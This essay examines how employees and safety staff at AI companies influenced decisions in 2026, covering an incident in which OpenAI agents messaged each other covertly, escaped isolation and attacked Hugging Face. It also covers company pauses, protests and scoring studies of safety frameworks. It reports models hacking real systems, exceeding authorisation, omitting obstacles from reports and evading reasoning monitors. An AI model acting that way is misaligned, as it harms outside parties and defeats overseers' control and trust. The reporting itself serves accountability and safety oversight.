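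Critics count Superalignment as the first of four such closures. *OpenAI Report Card* also lists the AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams, and claims that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack. The site relies on a careers blog for the whole list, which is weak support for such a serious claim, and it does not separate staff who left from staff who moved to other teams. Some of the work has continued. The safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 still contains a preparedness assessment, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

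OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, according to *Not For Private Gain*. Brockman later said that departures of OpenAI's leaders were not "atypical" and only drew more attention than they would elsewhere (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*). He may be right about the overall rate, but a company that loses its head of safety loses someone senior enough to make colleagues listen, and a replacement needs time to earn that standing.

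By 9 October 2026 OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Another, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC and the advisory group that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak as openly as before. They denied being the source of a press leak. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement.

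Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals. Even if it did, the dismissals can still discourage other employees, because those who do not know exactly what is forbidden may also avoid what is allowed. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

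### Two months of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Not For Private Gain pieces together what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack from the company's own disclosures and other public accounts.

From 12 May 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. A team at the company noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, employees responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. Staff repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

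The advice of 27 June may have looked reasonable, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, and responders who stopped a test at every alarming sign would rarely finish one. Resuming the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, since by then OpenAI's staff had seen unauthorised messages, suspicious activity and a crashed server within about two months. Different teams may have known about each of these, and perhaps nobody connected them. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that some staff had come to consider such behaviour normal.

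Commercial pressure may have played a part, but the known facts can be explained without it. Stopping one test for a few days in June would have been a minor disruption for OpenAI compared with delaying a product, and there is no public account of a manager overruling a safety team that wanted to stop. The evidence so far suggests that the employees who examined the problem misjudged it. A stronger board would not have corrected that mistake unless somebody had told the directors about the alert.

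OpenAI had also failed to use chain-of-thought monitors, which might have shown the staff more. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring models inside the company, but it acknowledged that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". KPBS reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI had evidently not made that monitoring a requirement for starting a test.

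California's Attorney General alleges in a complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Better monitoring helps staff who miss a sign, but staff who see one and carry on need a rule that makes them stop, or a colleague with the authority to stop them. Neither "ignored" nor "missed" describes the events of 27 June well, because the responders saw the activity, investigated it and decided that the test could continue. A rule that any unexplained contact between isolated agents halts a test would have removed that decision from them, but it would also have caused some false alarms.

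Other employees had worried about security for years. Five people told Reuters that staff had taken concerns to OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). They described overly broad access to internal documents, and researchers who often changed testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate, restricted systems. Many of the warnings were about spies and leaks, so they did not predict the attack on Hugging Face. Still, the reported concerns show that employees could bring security problems to the board, and that some weaknesses remained afterwards.

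In August 2026, after the attack, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that figure is right, the attack led within weeks to a large increase in security staffing that years of internal warnings had apparently not produced.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments. Both companies stopped more work in the autumn.

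| Work stopped | How long | Had harm already occurred? | Did the public know of a problem first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's training, August | Two weeks for one kind of training; until 28 August for the largest run | Yes, the attack on Hugging Face | Yes |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, September | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access; OpenAI says it contained the incident | Not of this incident |
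| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead | None known from this model | Not of a problem with this model |
| Anthropic's hacking tests and riskier training environments, summer | Several weeks | Yes, its models had broken into three organisations | Yes, by the time Anthropic announced the pause |
| One stage of Anthropic's pre-training, disclosed in November | Not disclosed | None known | No |

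OpenAI uses "we" when describing its pauses, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety team demanded them, management volunteered them or the SSC asked for them. This makes it harder to judge how much power insiders have. A chief executive who stops work because a state attorney general is investigating is responding to outside pressure, even if the safety staff had wanted to stop for months.

Brockman described the response to the July attack as a "very painful" reset of the company's processes, and said that OpenAI had slowed several runs (Exame). The delay was moderate, since the 11 days in September are a tenth of the roughly 110 days between major models in the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, so the slowdown hurt its progress against rivals more than its immediate income.

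In September, OpenAI stopped most work on its best models when one of them reached the internet. The pause began around the day of the incident, several days before the public heard of either, so press coverage of the incident did not force the decision. However, OpenAI had already spent two months under scrutiny for a much worse failure. The pause was also a change from before July, when staff had seen agents communicating without permission and had carried on.

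OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to restart. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the closed environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That wording does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until it published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, so anyone outside the company who thought the restart premature learned of it three weeks late.

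The day before that post, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

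GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of internal testing stopping a release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions. If the company had planned to release it in October, the delay was short, because GPT-6.2 Astra followed between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date.

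It is unclear how much safer the replacement is. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests of whether it pursues the goals people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting such results plainly, but expects that monitoring a model's reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so the published results do not show whether OpenAI had corrected the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

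Anthropic's summer pause followed a failure at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and that it found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and broken into real systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic disclosed the cases itself, which counts in its favour, but its staff might have kept missing them if OpenAI's failure had not become public.

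Anthropic also told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pre-training, the first and most expensive part of building a model, to strengthen safety (Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026)). No known harm or exposure preceded the delay, so it might be the clearest case of a developer acting in advance. However, Anthropic has given too little detail to tell whether the delay lasted days or months.

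### The dispute over the next models

The pauses of August and September have ended, and employees are now debating a larger one. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions for a report published on 24 November 2026. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that their next models are better at mathematics, science and AI research than any model yet released, but are harder to control in internal tests. The options under discussion include keeping future frontier models inside the companies and halting the training of more advanced ones. Exame notes that neither company has announced such a decision.

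The argument at OpenAI involves some of its most senior people. On 22 November, Pachocki publicly called for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Brockman, meanwhile, is pushing the company towards cybersecurity products and, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, a confrontation over safety. He has shown that he can remove senior colleagues. In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months.

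A developer that keeps a model to itself loses sales but can still use the model to speed up its own research. The danger also remains, as Anthropic acknowledged to Axios and as the attack on Hugging Face had shown. Halting training would prevent more of the harm, but the developer would lose its competitive position as well as sales.

Pachocki is better placed to press for a halt than Leike was in 2024. Leike had to ask for computing power, while Pachocki appears to be one of the two executives who allocate OpenAI's research computing, so he could slow a training run by giving it less.

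## Case reports: what employee protest has changed

Few employees can slow a training run by giving it less computing power, as Pachocki could. Employees can also protest outside the formal reporting channels by signing an open letter, refusing a task, resigning in public or threatening to leave together. Google's employees won the best-known victory of this kind in 2018, when the company gave up a military contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the promise lasted less than seven years.

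### Google and Project Maven

Google supplied technology for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. The number of signatories later reached about 4,000, nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned. In a related protest, nine engineers reportedly refused to build a security feature that Google needed for classified work, and managers postponed it.

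In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, though the employees had wanted it cancelled immediately. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

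The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, a tiny sum for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion. Executives had hoped it would lead to much larger military contracts. In June 2018 they gave up that prospect, but very little existing income. The programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

A year after the letter, Google had left Maven and its principles were in force. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025 and announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Like a safety framework, the principles were a public promise that management could rewrite. Employees who wanted to preserve the promise had to win the same argument again in less favourable conditions.

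### Later protests against military work

In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of the division, signed a letter urging Google to end its contracts with military organisations, but Google kept them. About the same share of staff had signed the Maven letter, so the share alone cannot explain why that protest succeeded and this one failed. The DeepMind staff made a much larger demand, that Google give up a whole group of customers. Google had also laid off about 12,000 people in 2023 and probably worried less than before about ordinary engineers leaving.

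Google has also dismissed protesters, firing dozens of US employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. HR NEWS reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London who worked on electricity grids, first learned of Nimbus from those dismissals. She joined a union drive and helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working.

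Liguori resigned in October 2026 with a letter to colleagues titled "Stay Human". She accused Google of complicity in genocide in Gaza. Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. She had come to think that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike that year. No large group at DeepMind has tried a strike, so nobody knows whether one would have worked.

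### Political donations at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had more success in 2026 with a demand that required almost nothing of the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes strict AI regulation, and pledged another $25 million. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's links to the fund, one employee told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

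On 1 June OpenAI said in a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Within weeks of the employees' complaints, it had also stopped supporting the liability bill and endorsed a much stricter one. The statement pleased several employees but left OpenAI's links to the fund unclear. The director of an affiliated group had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders, which both OpenAI and the super PAC deny.

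By July, seven employees had given more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival fund that backs candidates who favour stricter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing, so the donations mattered more as a public embarrassment to Brockman than as election spending. Leaked messages show that staff also warned managers about researchers leaving for Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026).

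In September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees. Brockman's message supports that, since he wrote that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here". However, Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, attributed the decision to pressure from his party's progressives, who had campaigned to make the fund toxic. Both groups may have contributed.

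The concession saved the Brockmans $25 million but did not undo their first donation. In October, the super PAC was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement by AI employees so far, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories feared that AI systems might soon improve their successors faster than people could understand or control them. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company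 to slow down yet.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the open letter, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total later reached 1,386. According to a rough count quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The count relies on LinkedIn for workforce sizes and understates support among senior researchers, who signed at a higher rate.

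Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki had signed it, so it was hardly a protest against management. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public list. Some may have worried more about future employers or the government than about their current managers.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 had asked for much more and attracted far fewer employees. It called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Only six Anthropic employees, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI had signed by November, none of them company leaders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The July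 request probably attracted more employees largely because it was milder, though the attack on Hugging Face and the example of senior colleagues must have helped.

thezvi thinks that the organisers judged this trade-off well, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, called the result "softpedaling". He objected to vague phrases such as "emerging risks", which could mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. The vagueness has a practical cost as well, since a signatory cannot later accuse an employer of breaking a promise that the letter never asked it to make.

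The companies could endorse the letter without having to do anything until governments acted. An agreed limit could even help a cautious developer by binding its rivals. The US government has so far offered little toward such a limit. Trump strongly opposes both limiting the pace of frontier AI development and any binding regulation, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, officials and the signatories of the White House accord set dates for hiring outside auditors and convening board committees. Those milestones concern controls inside each company and would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

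### The public resignations of 2026

In February 2026, several safety researchers left AI developers within one week. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and published his resignation letter, according to Future Humanism's *The People Who Built AI Safety Are Walking Away* (2026). Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two weeks after that article appeared. There is no sign that his departure delayed or hastened the change.

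Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic on 8 September after three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought the world might need costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. His posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

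Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving them up made it harder to dismiss him as promoting the company's technology for profit. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He warned about what competition would make companies do, and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment.

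Anthropic's staff largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

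Less changed in practice than the agreement suggested. In October Anthropic gave staff of the evaluator METR "employee-like access" to its systems but advised its own employees not to share its model designs, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. No developer adopted a ban on improving capabilities, and Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November. Coxon's resignation may have sped up Amodei's essay, but the attack on Hugging Face, the July letter and the August pauses had all come first.

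### Why companies granted some demands

The table compares the protests for which the demand and the outcome are clearest.

| Protest | Known support | What granting the demand would cost | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000, nearly 5% of staff | One small contract and the prospect of larger ones | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in 2025 |
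| DeepMind letter on military contracts, 2024 | Nearly 200, about 5% of the division | All military customers | Google kept the contracts and added a classified one |
| OpenAI staff against Brockman's donations, 2026 | Total unknown; seven funded a rival | Nothing for the company | Brockman withheld the second $25 million |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,386; between 2% and 10% of staff at the main developers on the first day | Nothing until governments act | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it; Trump opposes pacing |
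| Coxon's call for a possible ban, 2026 | One resignation; many colleagues agreed | Possibly the lead over rivals, and much future revenue | No ban; more access for outside evaluators |

How much a company would have to give up predicts these outcomes better than the number of protesters does. Companies granted demands that required them to give up little, and they answered the bigger ones with words, partial measures or refusal. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the best-known protests may not be typical, but the bargaining example suggests the same pattern.

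A company has more to lose by refusing employees whose skills are scarce. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objections work partly because developers fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire good people. Good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. At $20 million each, a dozen would be worth $240 million, a little more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of losing them could easily secure a new policy on political donations, but it would do little to make a company accept the commercial cost of a six-month pause, unless it could not replace them at any price.

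Employees may lose that leverage, their strongest bargaining tool, just as the models become dangerous enough for them to need it. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems able to do AI research could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027.

Employees can believably threaten to leave when a rival would hire them, and the threat is more clearly about safety when that rival has a better reputation for it. OpenAI's staff could name Anthropic as such a rival. Amodei describes a milder version of this pressure in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei also has an interest in claiming that his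 company's caution spreads to others.

Press attention can produce a concession even when employees play no visible part. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. After fierce criticism online, the company said it would rewrite those provisions, according to Wiblin. When employees and outsiders object together, as they did over Brockman's donations, nobody can say with confidence whose pressure mattered. New laws and safety incidents make the cause even harder to identify, since a company that has just suffered a public failure may make changes its staff had wanted for years.

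### When employees defend their shares

Employees do not always use this power for safety. In November 2023, about 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, a far higher proportion than has signed any letter about safety. That protest had all the advantages the DeepMind letter lacked. Among them, Microsoft was ready to hire the signatories, and their demand protected the value of their shares.

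Employees who call for a pause are asking colleagues to accept a financial loss. Six people told The Irish Times that some employees urged executives to pause development after Coxon resigned. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. No large group at either company is known to have demanded that its employer stop alone. Many employees may sincerely believe that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals, but that belief also protects the value of their shares.

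### Leaving or staying to object

The main argument against resigning is that it removes the people most willing to object. A contributor to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online discussion of whether staff should quit, argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the work and care much less about the danger. At Anthropic, for example, if 100 of the 546 employees in the July count had resigned, the company would have lost less than 2 per cent of its workforce but 18 per cent of the people who had signed.

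Staying has value only if the employee can later use the position to do something useful. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts the common plan of staying to sound the alarm in an emergency. Companies worried about leaks will probably restrict the most important information to senior researchers, and tighten the restrictions as the stakes rise. An employee also needs clear evidence to sound the alarm, and gets only one chance. A junior engineer could therefore spend years helping to build more capable models while waiting for a warning sign that only senior colleagues would see.

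Coxon's departure suggests that an employee who leaves can strengthen colleagues who stay. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Workers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts, and many met to organise, according to The Irish Times. Anthropic lost little internal opposition when he left, because he had been there for only four months and did not lead a team. OpenAI lost more when Leike, who led a team, left.

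What the public learns from a resignation depends on what the employee knew and is free to say. Coxon told people how frightened insiders were, which they could not have learned from a safety framework. He released no document or test result that would let them check whether Anthropic had kept a particular promise. Employees who have such evidence may be bound by confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements.

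Employees who stay also risk dismissal. Before OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they had warned internally about possible new model designs that would be more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, which they dispute. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's research leaders have since agreed with them that keeping models open to monitoring needs an industry-wide commitment. Wang had also coined the term "pacing", according to Korbak and colleagues, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the letter that popularized it.

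Employees can no longer threaten to resign once they have left, so a joint threat made in advance may achieve more than separate resignations. Astral Codex Ten proposes that researchers form unions or looser groups. US law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, including some safety demands, such as those about staffing or whistleblower protection. It does not protect workers who strike over a public danger unrelated to their jobs, though a company might still hesitate to fire dozens of people it could not replace.

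Such groups could also address the fear that a rival will do what one company refuses to do. Suppose OpenAI's managers expected Anthropic to build a design that was harder to monitor, and ordered their own staff to build it first. Staff at both companies could agree to refuse the work. Competition law restricts such agreements between workers less than those between companies, but Astral Codex Ten concedes that this example may be borderline legal. It also concedes that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the design. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps employees who want to organise, but there is no public account of it winning a concession from a developer.

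## Scoring studies: do companies keep their published promises?

Case reports cover disputes that became public. Scoring studies judge a group of companies by the same criteria, so companies that stay out of the news get the same attention as those in the headlines. The three main studies all rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two. But they rely largely on what companies publish about themselves, so a company can raise its score by describing its procedures in more detail without changing how it acts.

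### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard, and firm wording earns more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the remaining criteria, and two more checked the results. The study gives a reason for each of the 780 scores, so companies can challenge the reasoning behind any score they disagree with.

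Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. The scale is harsh because it measures a young industry against standards that other industries took decades to develop. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score 54 per cent, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and a company that copied the best existing practices would score 75. Developers that want a risk committee or an audit unit could use those at banks as a model.

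Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 per cent. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 per cent for a board committee on risk, while no other company scored above 25 per cent. OpenAI earned its score with a passage that lets the Safety and Security Committee review management's decisions and lets the board reverse them. Naver's score rests only on wording, whereas Zico Kolter's later testimony about two delayed models suggests that OpenAI's committee has real power.

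These scores are based on what companies wrote in their frameworks, not on what they did. xAI got 75 per cent for its promises to tell the public about risks, although it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its test results. A company that was careful in practice but published a framework with little detail would lose marks. The scorers checked whether a framework described a process but did not judge its quality, so a danger threshold set too high to catch anything could still score well. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and second in governance.

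### The promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government on subjects such as testing, security and research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that they had done what they promised.

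Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6 per cent. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, so the scorers were only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed and settled each disputed answer. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

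The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

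One question that bears directly on insiders was whether the companies had kept their promise to empower their trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection passed, while OpenAI and Anthropic failed. Google and Inflection had published documents showing that safety assessments were part of their launch procedures and that the teams could block malicious users. But a team that can block a malicious user cannot necessarily block a release, so passing does not show that safety staff could hold the company to a costly promise.

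A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate document, which does not show that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security details private. Some passes were also easy to get. The average for marking AI-made images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies with no image or audio models passed automatically.

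### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. It used public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

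Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in one passage, without explaining the difference. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Companies also earn credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey.

The index's evidence ended on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The index put OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers, but warned that the outside testing finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using a model widely. The praise may have been fair, but a high grade for assessing risk did not mean that OpenAI could contain a model during a test.

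OpenAI's grade fell to a C from the C+ it received in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered evidence up to 8 November 2025. The newer index added indicators for safety incidents and military work and had one new reviewer, so the lower grade does not prove that OpenAI's conduct had worsened.

The results for the five main developers are easiest to compare side by side.

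| Developer | Framework overall (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework's governance section | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Index overall (Future of Life Institute) | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 80% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 83% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 77% (Google) | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 67% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Not scored | F | F |

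Google's results vary the most between studies. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any suitable document that Google had published, while Stelling and colleagues read only DeepMind's safety framework, which mentions "appropriate" governance bodies without naming them. Google may well have procedures that the framework leaves out, but an employee who wanted to use the framework to stop a release would not learn from it whom to approach.

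The agreement between studies at the top of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its own reviewers gave the grades. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### OpenAI's missing rules for a Critical model

Checking whether a company keeps its promises takes more work than scoring the promises as written, because someone has to follow a particular promise until keeping it requires the company to give something up. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), faced such a test in August 2026. It tracks dangerous abilities in three areas, including hacking, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. It describes in some detail the security that a High model needs. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical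 model, but left the safeguards for that level to a later update, which it intended to make before any model reached it.

Stelling and colleagues had already marked OpenAI down for this gap, giving it 10 per cent for stating how secure its models had to be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it released the model (*Safety overview*, 2026). According to Not For Private Gain, the framework still contained no safeguards for a Critical model.

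OpenAI responded to the danger by pausing some training and testing in August, isolating its test environments, restricting the model's network access and strengthening the protection of its weights. It also accepted some commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

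OpenAI had intended to update the document first but did not. It is harder to judge whether it also broke its promise to halt development, because it paused some work and announced new safeguards before restarting its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards as improvised. They may have been good, but OpenAI had not set a standard in advance that anyone could compare them with. It chose the standard when Astra was nearly ready to sell, which was when commercial pressure was strongest.

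The same critics argue that OpenAI had already weakened its promises in May 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the new rules in California and Europe. They compare the two documents on four points.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
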